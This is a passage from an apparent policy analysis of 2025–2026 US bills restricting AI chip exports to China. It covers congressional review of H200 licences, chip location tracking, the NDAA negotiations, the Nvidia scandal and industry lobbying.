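The 30 days begin when the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees receive the file. If it arrives on 1 March, BIS can issue the licence on 31 March. If it arrives between 10 July and 7 September, BIS must give 60 days' notice. Even then, the June text gives Congress only 30 days to enact a blocking resolution, which looks like a drafting mistake. In a summer review, Congress would lose its chance under the bill to block the sale 30 days before the notice period ended.

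To block the sale, both chambers must pass the same joint resolution and send it to the president, who can veto it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress may not overrule the executive without sending the measure to the president. The text also provides no fast procedure, so party leaders can decline to schedule a vote, and ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto. If he takes all ten, Congress must pass the resolution within about two and a half weeks of receiving the file to leave time for an override before the 30 days expire. Congress could still pass a law against the sale after that, but he could veto that too.

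An override requires two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. A veto therefore stands if 146 representatives or 34 senators support it, and either party normally has more than that in both chambers. Congress has never overridden a veto of a resolution against an arms sale. In 2019 it passed several against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. The committee's 42–2 vote for the bill is a poor guide to an override vote, because those members were voting for a procedure rather than against a particular deal their president had made.

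The president would therefore very probably get his H200 licence, but the review would tell Congress the buyer and the number of chips after he had promised the sale and before he could deliver it. Opponents would have a month to attack the bargain, and Beijing would have a reason to withhold its side until the licence was issued. Khawam thinks the review's main effect would be to make the administration spend political capital on each controversial sale.

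The informal holds that Congress uses on arms sales might not develop for chip exports. Khawam points out that such holds depend on both branches wanting them to work, whereas this bill would constrain an administration that opposes it. The custom is fragile even for arms sales. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a committee's hold and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

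Banks's April bill has the same 30-day wait but no clause on joint resolutions. The omission makes little legal difference, since Congress can pass a law blocking a sale without such a clause.

If Beijing insisted on Blackwell chips, BIS would have to refuse the licence, and the president would have to ask Congress to change the law. That would take a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could block the sale. By contrast, the support of a third of one chamber is enough to protect an H200 sale.

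### Tracking chips after they leave

The Chip Security Act would hinder accommodation much less. Mast's committee approved it in March 2026 without a dissenting vote. He wanted assurance that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Bill Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor, offered it as a separate amendment to the House defence package. His amendment has the same title as Mast's, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

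Huizenga's text gives the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible security mechanisms, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finalize it. After that, advanced data-centre chips could be exported only with a reliable way to check whether they had been illegally diverted. This could be an on-site audit, a sworn statement from a trusted American operator or an electronic location check, and Commerce could vary the requirement by region and by company. The text does not require Commerce to mandate a kill switch or location checks that need hardware changes.

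Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its existing powers could not deal with foreign chips that escaped the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The text has no expiry date, though the yearly reviews of possible improvements end after a few years.

The bill would not prohibit any sale to China that BIS was otherwise willing to license. It might help a president defend such a sale, because tracking would let him answer the objection that chips can't be traced once they arrive. Commerce's report must also recommend any changes to export controls that would allow more flexibility about where tracked chips may go. But Beijing might refuse the chips because of the tracking. It cited security concerns when it told Chinese companies not to buy the H20.

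The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, sponsored by Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, would reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling. They would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects because of original information they provide. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of a credible report within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The fines would pay for the programme. The bill passed the Senate unanimously in May 2026. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), published by Warner's office, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.

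An administration that wanted calm relations with Beijing could let enforcement weaken without announcing a concession. This bill would make that harder to hide, because informants would have money at stake. It would not restrict talks, guardrails or licensed sales.

### Could location checks verify an agreement?

One electronic method that Huizenga's text allows is a ping, in which a trusted server in a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that returns within two milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 300 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. Faking a nearby location would require something harder, such as extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and installing it in a computer near the server.

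The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each. If the two governments agreed to declare their large data centres, Washington could use the record to help check China's declaration against the American chips it knew about. On-site audits would help more, because they resemble arms-control inspections and both governments could adapt them.

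The record would be of limited value because it would leave out chips made by Huawei and other Chinese firms, and chips that smugglers moved before the tracking began. At the hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. A chip's location is also weak evidence of how it is used, and most proposed guardrails concern what people do with AI systems, such as how they test a powerful model before releasing it.

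Huizenga's text exempts chips in the United States, so American officials would learn about Chinese data centres while Chinese officials learned nothing about American ones. Beijing would have little reason to accept such a one-sided arrangement as the basis of a treaty or an executive agreement. The Chip Security Act could still produce tested methods and people who know how to run them. Industry has already started this work. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track processors for government audits.

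### Chipmaking machines and rented computing power

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American, Dutch and Japanese companies control the supply of the most advanced machines. Khawam says China's main difficulty is the quantity of good chips it can make, as well as their quality. The bill would restrict sales and servicing by the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls with Washington's. If they refused, Washington would presumably apply its own rules to their companies.

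Of the five bills, this one bears most directly on rough parity. China could not rely on parity built from imported American chips, because a later president could stop the sales. Parity built in Chinese factories would be more durable, but those factories still need foreign machines and people to maintain them. Hawks therefore want to act before China can replace the machines. A president who wanted to leave room for Chinese progress could otherwise settle the matter gradually with The Hague and Tokyo, but the bill would impose a statutory deadline.

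Negotiators gave the president back some discretion. An earlier version would have banned foreign companies from servicing restricted machines in China. The December version would allow it with American permission, so a president could offer Beijing continued maintenance as part of a bargain. ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, would welcome such an offer.

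Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on computers in other countries. Export law was written for goods that cross borders, so it fits this arrangement badly. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access in the same way as exports but would not require it to, so an accommodating president could decline to use the power. The December defence package contains separate language on remote access, backed by the Republican senator Dave McCormick. If the final version makes those controls mandatory, a president could no longer make a concession to China by leaving remote access uncontrolled.

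### Leverage, or a concession lost

Supporters of statutory controls can argue that the controls would help a president bargain. A president who cannot allow Blackwell sales on his own authority can tell Xi that only a large concession would persuade Congress to allow them. Putnam calls this having a small win-set, meaning that few deals could win approval at home. The president also could not give up the chips too easily to get a trade deal. McGuire considers China's hesitation over buying the H200 almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Such tactics work less well when the other side cannot improve its offer.

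Beijing appears to care about the bills. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to add three of them to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). But denouncing the plan required no concession, so it is weak evidence of what China would give up to have the controls removed.

The opposing argument is that a president can trade only what he can deliver. If Chinese negotiators doubt that Congress would repeal the Blackwell ban, they will offer little for a promise to seek repeal. Khawam, who supports congressional oversight, also argues against the flat ban, because a prohibition reflects the threat as lawmakers saw it when they voted and can survive through inertia after the reasons for it have weakened. He sees a strong case for subjecting the most advanced chips to notification and review as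 well, with informal holds and no emergency waiver. An administration could then sound out Congress in private and drop a sale without a public defeat.

Hawks who oppose all AI chip exports to China, as McGuire does, would not mind losing the concession. The leverage Sacks has in mind comes from selling the chips, so a ban would remove it.

A ban's value as leverage probably depends on how the negotiator can lift it. A law could let the president suspend a ban once China had met a stated condition, which would give Beijing a reason to meet it. Neither Mast's text nor Huizenga's does this. Mast's would let BIS revise the thresholds after two years on grounds of American national security, and Huizenga's waiver depends largely on American competitiveness. The ban in the December version would end after 18 months, so Beijing could wait and hope that Congress did not renew it.

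The review of H200 sales might make a promise to license them more believable. A licence that had survived 30 days in Congress would look more secure to Beijing than one that BIS had issued alone. But Chinese negotiators would know that the same law had first cancelled licences that BIS had already granted.

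## Why a chip bill failed in 2025 and three advanced in 2026

Congress seldom passes export laws as standalone bills. The Export Control Reform Act and the 1999 change to satellite licensing both passed as part of the annual defence bill, and members who want limits on AI chips have tried that route two years running. Congressional leaders dropped the members' 2025 bill, the GAIN AI Act, at the last stage, but in 2026 they agreed to include three bills, at least one of which is much harsher on China than the GAIN AI Act was.

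### A bill that passes every year

The NDAA sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises its spending. It has become law 65 years in a row, according to the Senate Republican Leader's office (2026), so people with other bills to pass try to attach them to it. A chip measure might wait years for floor time as a separate bill. If it is part of the NDAA, few members who dislike it will vote against it, because they would also be voting against soldiers' pay.

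The Armed Services Committee in each chamber writes a version of the annual defense bill, which the full chamber then amends and passes. In the Senate, the committee's leaders gather the changes they have agreed on into a "manager's amendment" that senators can adopt in a single vote. Negotiators then merge the House and Senate texts, and both chambers must approve the compromise before it goes to the president, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. In recent years the leaders of the two committees have usually merged the texts in private talks. By the time ordinary members see the result, they can generally only accept or reject all of it.

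A small number of people can therefore keep a measure out. The chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services committees control the draft. By custom, they seek consent from the committees that handle a subject, which for export controls are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader can also object, because they decide whether to bring the text to a vote. The president has no formal part in these talks but can press anyone who does. *Congress Steps Towards Tightening Limits on AI Chip Sales to China*, in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, notes that the White House usually seeks its last changes while negotiators are merging the two versions.

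After that, a president who objects to one clause must veto the whole bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, doubts that Trump would. He told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants more defence spending and money for the war in Iran, so he will have to sign almost anything in the bill. This is a little too strong, because the NDAA only authorises spending. Separate appropriations bills supply the money, so a veto would not by itself stop the war. Trump has also vetoed a defence bill before, in December 2020, partly because it left social media companies' legal protections in place. Congress overrode him within days, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. West is still probably right about the incentive, since a president who vetoes the defence bill takes the blame for delaying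 it and may be overridden anyway.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required companies to offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who later introduced the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act, led the effort to pass it. Technology companies and their trade groups argued that the measure would restrict competition and weaken innovation, but the Senate easily passed it on 9 October 2025 as part of its defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called the vote a setback for the chip industry.

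Banks conceded little when he revised the bill two weeks later, saying he had "made it stronger in a lot of ways", according to Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025). Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) reported that in early November the provision was still in the Senate's text and Nvidia still opposed it.

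The bill failed in the final negotiations. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, Nvidia led the campaign to remove it, with the White House's support. House leaders also opposed it. On 3 December, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left it out. Trump did not have to threaten a veto publicly or gather votes against it, because the people deciding what went into the text agreed with or deferred to him.

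Lawmakers were still willing to put other restrictions on China in the same bill. The Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) lists the measures that its chairman, Tim Scott, was proudest of, including limits on American investment in China and closer oversight of foreign land purchases near military bases. The Senate passed the final bill 77 to 20, and Trump signed it the next day, according to the committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025).

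Trump had announced the H200 sales on 8 December, before the Senate's vote. If the GAIN AI Act had been in the bill, Nvidia would have had to offer those chips to American customers first. The administration's January 2026 rule partly overlaps with that requirement, since it makes exporters certify that American customers will face no delay. So the White House may have objected less to serving Americans first than to having Congress write that into law, which a president could not change alone.

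The chip bill's supporters responded to its defeat by seeking stricter limits. GAIN would only have made sellers serve other buyers before China. On 4 December, a day after the news that GAIN had been dropped, senators from both parties introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports Act. It would have ordered the Commerce Department to halt licences for at least 30 months for any chip more powerful than those it already allowed China to buy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025).

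### The three bills before November 2026

The H200 decision gave the hawks a specific sale to object to. Six weeks later, Mast's committee approved the OVERWATCH Act almost unanimously in a recorded vote. House leaders had helped remove a Senate provision in 2025, but in 2026 a House committee with a Republican chairman was seeking limits itself.

Smuggling gave the bills' supporters a second argument. In March 2026 federal prosecutors brought a smuggling indictment in a case involving Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The case bore most directly on the Chip Security Act, which Mast's committee approved that month. It came too late to explain the OVERWATCH vote in January. An indictment is only an accusation, but prosecutors' willingness to take the case to court made it harder to describe smuggling as a think-tank theory.

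By mid-July, all three bills were in the Senate's planned manager's amendment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that Jim Banks's Senate office reposted, reports that Banks and Elizabeth Warren led the lobbying for their inclusion and treats the result as a sign of broad support among senior senators. The technology industry opposed all three bills, and the administration had not yet taken a public position on them. The Blackwell ban's term had already been shortened to 18 months.

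In July the defence bill itself ran into opposition. On 14 July a motion to begin debate in the Senate won 50 votes to 46, ten short of the 60 it needed (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026). Democrats objected to the Iran war and to the bill's price of about $1.15 trillion. All nine votes against the bill in the Armed Services Committee had also come from Democrats. A week later the House passed its version by 216 to 212, with six Democrats in favour and 205 against (MS Now, *Democrats turn annual defense bill into a vote on Trump’s Iran war*, 2026).

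House Republicans' rule for the debate provided for joining the defence bill to the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter identification requirements on voters. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until that act reached him, but Republican leaders in the Senate said they did not have the votes for it. If Trump kept to his position, he could reject a defence bill for reasons unrelated to chips.

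So the three bills were in some ways worse placed than GAIN had been at the same point in the year, when the full Senate had already passed it. When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, summarized the bill's provisions in mid-October 2026, the only Senate version available was still the committee's. The manager's amendment was meant for a debate that Democrats had blocked.

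The bills had wider political backing, though. In September conservative groups endorsed them in a letter. The letter probably mattered more to Republicans than another appeal from Democrats would have, because it let Republicans oppose chip sales and still claim to stand with the conservative movement, if not with the White House. Democrats were making their own case at the time. During Xi's visit to Washington, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, appeared with Warren and Andy Kim to press Trump over his dealings with Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

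### Huang's resignation and Scott's approval

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an ally of Trump, resigned in November. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that he left after accounts of a romantic relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. The case is connected to export policy because she had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted AI chips.

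The affair linked two worries that members of Congress already had, Chinese espionage and smuggled chips, to the man who had argued most prominently for selling to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 12 November that he favoured limiting China's access to the technology and saw "a developing consensus in Congress". His leadership had opposed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. A Senate aide told Reuters that Republicans were keen to attach new chip restrictions to the defence bill. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes many Republicans joining Democrats in turning against Nvidia.

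Lawmakers criticised Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, and they questioned whether it was properly supervising Nvidia's exports. Reuters' sources said senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. On 19 November Mast published the licence records. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that they included approvals for 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon had added some of the approved buyers to its list of Chinese military companies only after they got their licences, so the approvals looked worse in hindsight than they would have at the time.

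Nvidia reinstated Huang, with Trump's help, 11 days after he resigned, but this did not calm Congress. House members interviewed Huang on 1 December. Lutnick had declined to appear before the Senate Banking Committee, but after Scott threatened to subpoena him, the White House said he would testify (Zimmermann, 2026, *Lutnick will testify after Tim Scott’s subpoena threat, White House says*).

Scott consented to the three bills on Thursday 3 December, shortly before he opened a nationally televised hearing with Huang. His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, says this was the first time he had signalled support for the bills.

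At the hearing, Huang said the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks asked why, then, Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act, which Huang had told reporters a year earlier was bad for the United States. Huang said he did not remember saying so and did not know the bill's details. Warren accused him of having previously lied about how much he knew about chips being diverted to China. Senators of both parties were harsh with him and next wanted to hear from Nvidia's board, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Touchberry (2026), in *Rubio, Bessent, Nvidia board in crosshairs after Huang testimony*.

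By 4 December neither chamber had voted on the combined defence bill. People familiar with the talks told Al-Eqtisadiah that the chip bills had undergone only slight changes. Trump has repeatedly said that he wants to keep Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips out of China, so he can hardly object to the best-known part of the OVERWATCH Act. He has more reason to object to congressional review of H200 sales, because it would apply to sales he approved.

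A veto would also be harder to override than the one in 2020. The July vote in the House fell 74 votes short of the 290 needed at full attendance. The final bill may do better, since negotiators have had to seek Democratic votes, but Democrats who oppose the Iran war would have to decide whether they wanted the chip limits enough to override a veto of the whole bill. Both chambers would have to vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, because the next Congress cannot override the veto.

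### Which change mattered

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in October | In the defence bill that the Senate had passed | In a planned amendment to a Senate bill that Democrats had blocked |
| House | Leaders opposed it | Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three; the Speaker backed chip limits in November |
| White House | Opposed it | No public position in July; Trump supports keeping Blackwell from China |
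| Industry | Opposed it, with Nvidia in the lead | Opposed all three |
| Nvidia's standing | Its chief executive had the president's ear | Congress was investigating the company and questioning its chief executive |
| On 3 December | Reported dropped | Last approval given |

Bipartisan agreement did not decide the outcome in either year. It carried GAIN through the Senate easily in October 2025, but the bill was dropped two months later. Agreement seems to get a measure as far as the final talks, where a few leaders decide. If it mattered more than that, GAIN would have had a better chance than the 2026 bills, because the Senate had passed it.

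Trump's opposition is the obvious explanation for the bill's failure in 2025. Congressional leaders accepted several China measures he could tolerate and removed the one he disliked. The 2026 bills don't test how far such opposition can go, because the White House did not publicly fight them as it had fought GAIN. One reason may be that the OVERWATCH Act bans the sale of chips that Trump says he does not want to sell. Another is surely that by November any official who defended Nvidia's sales risked being called as the next witness. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips. He put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. Both outcomes have more or less come about, but there is no direct evidence that anyone struck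 such a deal.

The effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the president's influence. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House wanted the same thing, so Nvidia's success may only show that winning is easy with the president's support. The events of 2026 are better evidence of lobbying's effect, because companies lost the main argument but still won some details. Toolmakers won the softer servicing rule in the MATCH Act, which would also require Washington to negotiate with allies before imposing its rules abroad. ASML and Tokyo Electron had no part in the Huang affair, which must have made it easier to listen to them. The shorter Blackwell ban dates from July, before the affair.

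The evidence that the scandal helped the bills advance is mostly timing. Johnson's statement, the threat to subpoena Lutnick and Scott's endorsement came within three weeks of each other, after months in which the bills had not moved. The scandal also made it harder to repeat the quiet method that had worked in 2025. In an ordinary December, a leader can take a clause out of a defence bill with little notice, but doing so for Nvidia in the week of a televised hearing would have drawn wide coverage. Republicans also seem to have felt less bound to protect the president. On the day of the hearing, Political Wire ran a headline that Tom Cotton would pursue the Nvidia investigation even if it implicated Trump.

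Still, other factors would have helped the bills even if Huang had kept his job. Members had written all three and voted on them in committee long before November. Scott had not endorsed them, but he might have agreed anyway, since committee chairs often withhold consent until the end to get something for it. The midterm elections had just passed, so Republicans no longer had to worry about that year's primaries. The Senate's defence bill had been short of 60 votes since July, which gave leaders a reason to include something that Democrats such as Warren wanted.

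With only two cases, and nearly everything different between them, we can't tell how much each of these factors counted. The most defensible reading is that the scandal turned a likely fight into an easy decision, but only because bills with large committee majorities were already finished. Had a similar scandal broken in 2025, only the much milder GAIN AI Act would have been ready to pass. Even this reading would be weaker if the final defence bill left out the three chip bills. If Trump vetoed the defence bill over chips and Congress overrode him, that would be the first real evidence that Congress can beat a determined president on this subject.

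The two years suggest a practical problem for a president who wants to keep chip exports as a bargaining tool. He has to persuade congressional leaders every December to leave such measures out, while the hawks need to succeed only once to enact the provisions that have no expiry date. A president who wanted those provisions gone would then have to persuade Congress to repeal them.

Both cases also concern limits on selling chips. Congress has not had to decide on a defence bill that would loosen those limits or forbid officials to negotiate AI guardrails with Beijing. The same leaders would control what went into such a bill, but they could learn little from Nvidia's troubles about how to vote.

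## What chipmakers, toolmakers and AI companies lobby for

Technology companies lobby for conflicting policies on China. Nvidia and AMD want to sell AI chips there. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of the same chips, supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese customers. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and stronger domestic AI rules, while some other AI companies and investors oppose such domestic rules, arguing that they would benefit China. A president who wanted to accommodate China could find corporate allies for some of the policies involved, but hardly any company supports all of them.

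### The companies that sell chips

Nvidia could make as much as $50 billion in a year from selling AI chips to China, according to *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*, an article about the company's campaign against the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia's public argument is about American leadership. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that "America must win the global AI competition". He wanted the world's AI to run on American technology, and Americans to get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest numbers. He also defended open models, which anyone can download and modify.

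The GAIN AI Act would have required something close to putting American buyers first. According to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, Nvidia said that it would not deprive American customers anyway, so a law was unnecessary and would only restrict global competition. One supporter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025), wanted sellers to "verify no domestic backlog" before exporting. With AI chips in short supply, that requirement might still have held up exports often.

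AMD has the same interest on a smaller scale. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, relays a Politico report that both companies stepped up their lobbying of the White House and senior Commerce officials in September 2026. They wanted the administration to get the AI OVERWATCH Act softened or removed from the defence bill, and they objected to proposed changes to the Chip Security Act.

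The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents American chip companies. In January 2025 it opposed the Biden administration's last big chip rule, which limited exports to most of the world, and asked that the incoming Trump administration decide the matter. Biden issued the rule anyway, and Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May.

### Companies with other interests

Equipment makers also earn a lot in China. Applied Materials, the largest American one, made about 30 percent of its revenue there in fiscal 2025. American toolmakers have long complained that Washington stops them from selling and servicing machines there while Dutch and Japanese competitors continue to do both. The MATCH Act would push allies to adopt the same rules, so Applied has less to lose from it than the Dutch firm ASML, and might even gain if Beijing did not retaliate. ASML's chief executive, Christophe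 Fouquet, said in 2024 that it was becoming harder to present the controls as a matter of national security.

Cloud companies mainly want a secure supply of chips, so Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act even though their main supplier opposed it. They also have some reason to like the OVERWATCH Act, which offers easier licensing to approved cloud companies. But rules on remote access could stop them from serving Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad. Microsoft reports spending roughly $10 million a year on federal lobbying, but this covers everything from taxes to government contracts, so the total is weak evidence of how hard it pushes on chips.

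The leading AI developers buy chips and compete with Chinese developers who want the same ones. In March 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy collected proposals for a national AI plan. In their submissions, Anthropic asked for tighter export controls, including on the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China at the time, and OpenAI also wanted to keep advanced American AI out of China's reach. Each company spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to their disclosures.

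Defence technology firms such as Palantir and Anduril have almost no business in China to protect. Beijing sanctioned Anduril's founder in December 2025 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Both firms sell to the Pentagon, which buys more when it worries more about China. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said either the United States or China will win in AI. These firms have little at stake in H200 sales and lobby mostly about procurement. They would probably care far more about a guardrail on military AI, since it could limit what they sell.

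### How Nvidia made its case

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (1 December 2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run an effort costing nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell to China. Three sources said he spoke to government officials, including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, several times a day.

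*Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a short news summary of the investigation, puts Nvidia's 2025 lobbying spending at nearly $5 million and the Semiconductor Industry Association's at $1.8 million, the most in the association's history. Together these come to less than $7 million, so the larger figure must cover a longer period or other spending. Nvidia had 4 lobbyists in 2022 and 34 by 2025. *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (Zafar) reports that the company spent nearly $1 million on lobbying in one quarter of 2025, about double what it spent in the first nine months of 2024.

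Teter also sat on the SIA's board and helped direct its lobbying. A former official of the association told CBS that he had co-opted it to fight stricter controls. Former colleagues and officials said he "steamrolled" policymakers. These people spoke anonymously, and some may have lost arguments to him, but the association's record spending fits their account. Through a trade group, a company in Nvidia's position can present its own interest as the whole industry's.

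Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Tim Teter oversaw legal affairs and compliance as well as lobbying, so the executive pressing officials for looser export rules was also responsible for the company's compliance with them. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that Teter also handled customer checks and dealings with government agencies. The New York Times had reported in November that Teter contacted the Commerce agents who were investigating Nvidia's partner Megaspeed.

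Huang dealt with Trump directly. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*, reports from the transcript that Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. He spoke to Trump a handful of times in a year, usually by phone, and generally went somewhere he could talk alone. Asked whether he had deleted messages to either man, he said he did not recall. In a January podcast interview quoted by Moore (2026), in *How Lutnick Gave Nvidia’s CEO a Direct Line to Trump*, Lutnick called Huang a national treasure and recalled promising him "really easy access to the president".

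Nvidia also gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, after a request from someone in the White House whom Huang said he could not identify. Lobbying totals do not include such gifts. This one was about five times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025, but only 0.05% of the $50 billion in possible sales.

Nvidia had a different message for the wider public. During the fight over the GAIN AI Act, it attacked the Republican-proposed rules as the product of left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Nvidia aimed the label at Republican readers, who might otherwise have seen the bill as a way to beat China. Conservative outlets carried milder versions of the industry's case. In a November column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged members to pass a defence bill that did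 not harm the AI chip industry, though he may have been expressing only his own opinion.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

The industry's main strategic argument is that export controls help the Chinese companies they are meant to hold back. If Chinese AI developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei. Huawei then earns the money to design better chips, and Chinese programmers learn to write software for its chips instead of Nvidia's. Washington also loses the influence that comes from being the supplier. In 2025, Huang warned that the United States could lose its AI leadership to Chinese firms, including Huawei, if it stopped American companies from selling in China, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick's Political Ties May Have Swayed Nvidia's AI Chip Sales*.

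The market has moved as Huang feared. Mills cites projections by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to 8 percent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50 percent.

But American controls may not have caused the projected fall. Washington loosened the rules on the H200 in January 2026, while Beijing was steering Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, as it had with the H20 the year before. China had also subsidised its chip industry for years before the 2022 controls. Hawks conclude that Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells, and will buy American chips only until it can do without them.

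They also reply that if Chinese factories already sell every good AI chip they can make, imports add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei. The January rule's cap would let China import about two H200s for every good AI chip its factories were expected to make in 2026. If China bought them all and used its own chips too, it would have about three times as many chips that year as it could make. Even if the imports displaced every Chinese chip, it would still have about twice as many.

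So the industry's argument works only if the sales Chinese chipmakers lose now weaken them enough in later years to outweigh the extra computing power China gets in the meantime. That could happen if demand limits Huawei, because a company that cannot sell its chips will not build more factories. It is much less likely if the limit is access to foreign machinery, as hawks believe, since the Chinese state can pay for factories but cannot easily buy the best tools. People who expect AI to advance very quickly will also give more weight to the next two years than to the next ten.

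Toolmakers can make a similar argument about Chinese equipment firms instead of Huawei. This argument is harder to test because nobody knows how soon Chinese machines could match ASML's best. Hawks answer that equipment controls matter most because, without the machines, China cannot make up for the chips it cannot import.

### Allies on chips but not on guardrails

Chip sellers would support the part of a restraint programme that loosens controls, and talks would suit them too. According to Mills, Huang said at a gala in New York in September 2026 that "competitors are still able to collaborate" and called for communication to limit harm from AI. Nvidia gives up nothing by talking about safety, and better relations would make its sales easier.

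An agreement to slow the training of the largest models would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, and rules on releasing powerful models could conflict with Huang's defence of open ones. Nvidia has also insulted many of the people who want such an agreement by attacking "doomers". TTNews counts AI safety advocates, along with China hawks, among the company's opponents over the GAIN AI Act.

Elizabeth Warren's position shows how hard it would be to bring these groups together. In her opening remarks at the December hearing, she said that Congress needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A president who used chip sales to win Beijing's agreement could gain Nvidia's help but lose Warren's. She might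 well vote for guardrails, but she would be very unlikely to vote for them in a package that also sold China more chips.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Some AI companies use competition with China mainly to argue against rules at home. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI said that America's lead was not wide and was narrowing. It asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with Washington. On copyright, it similarly argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

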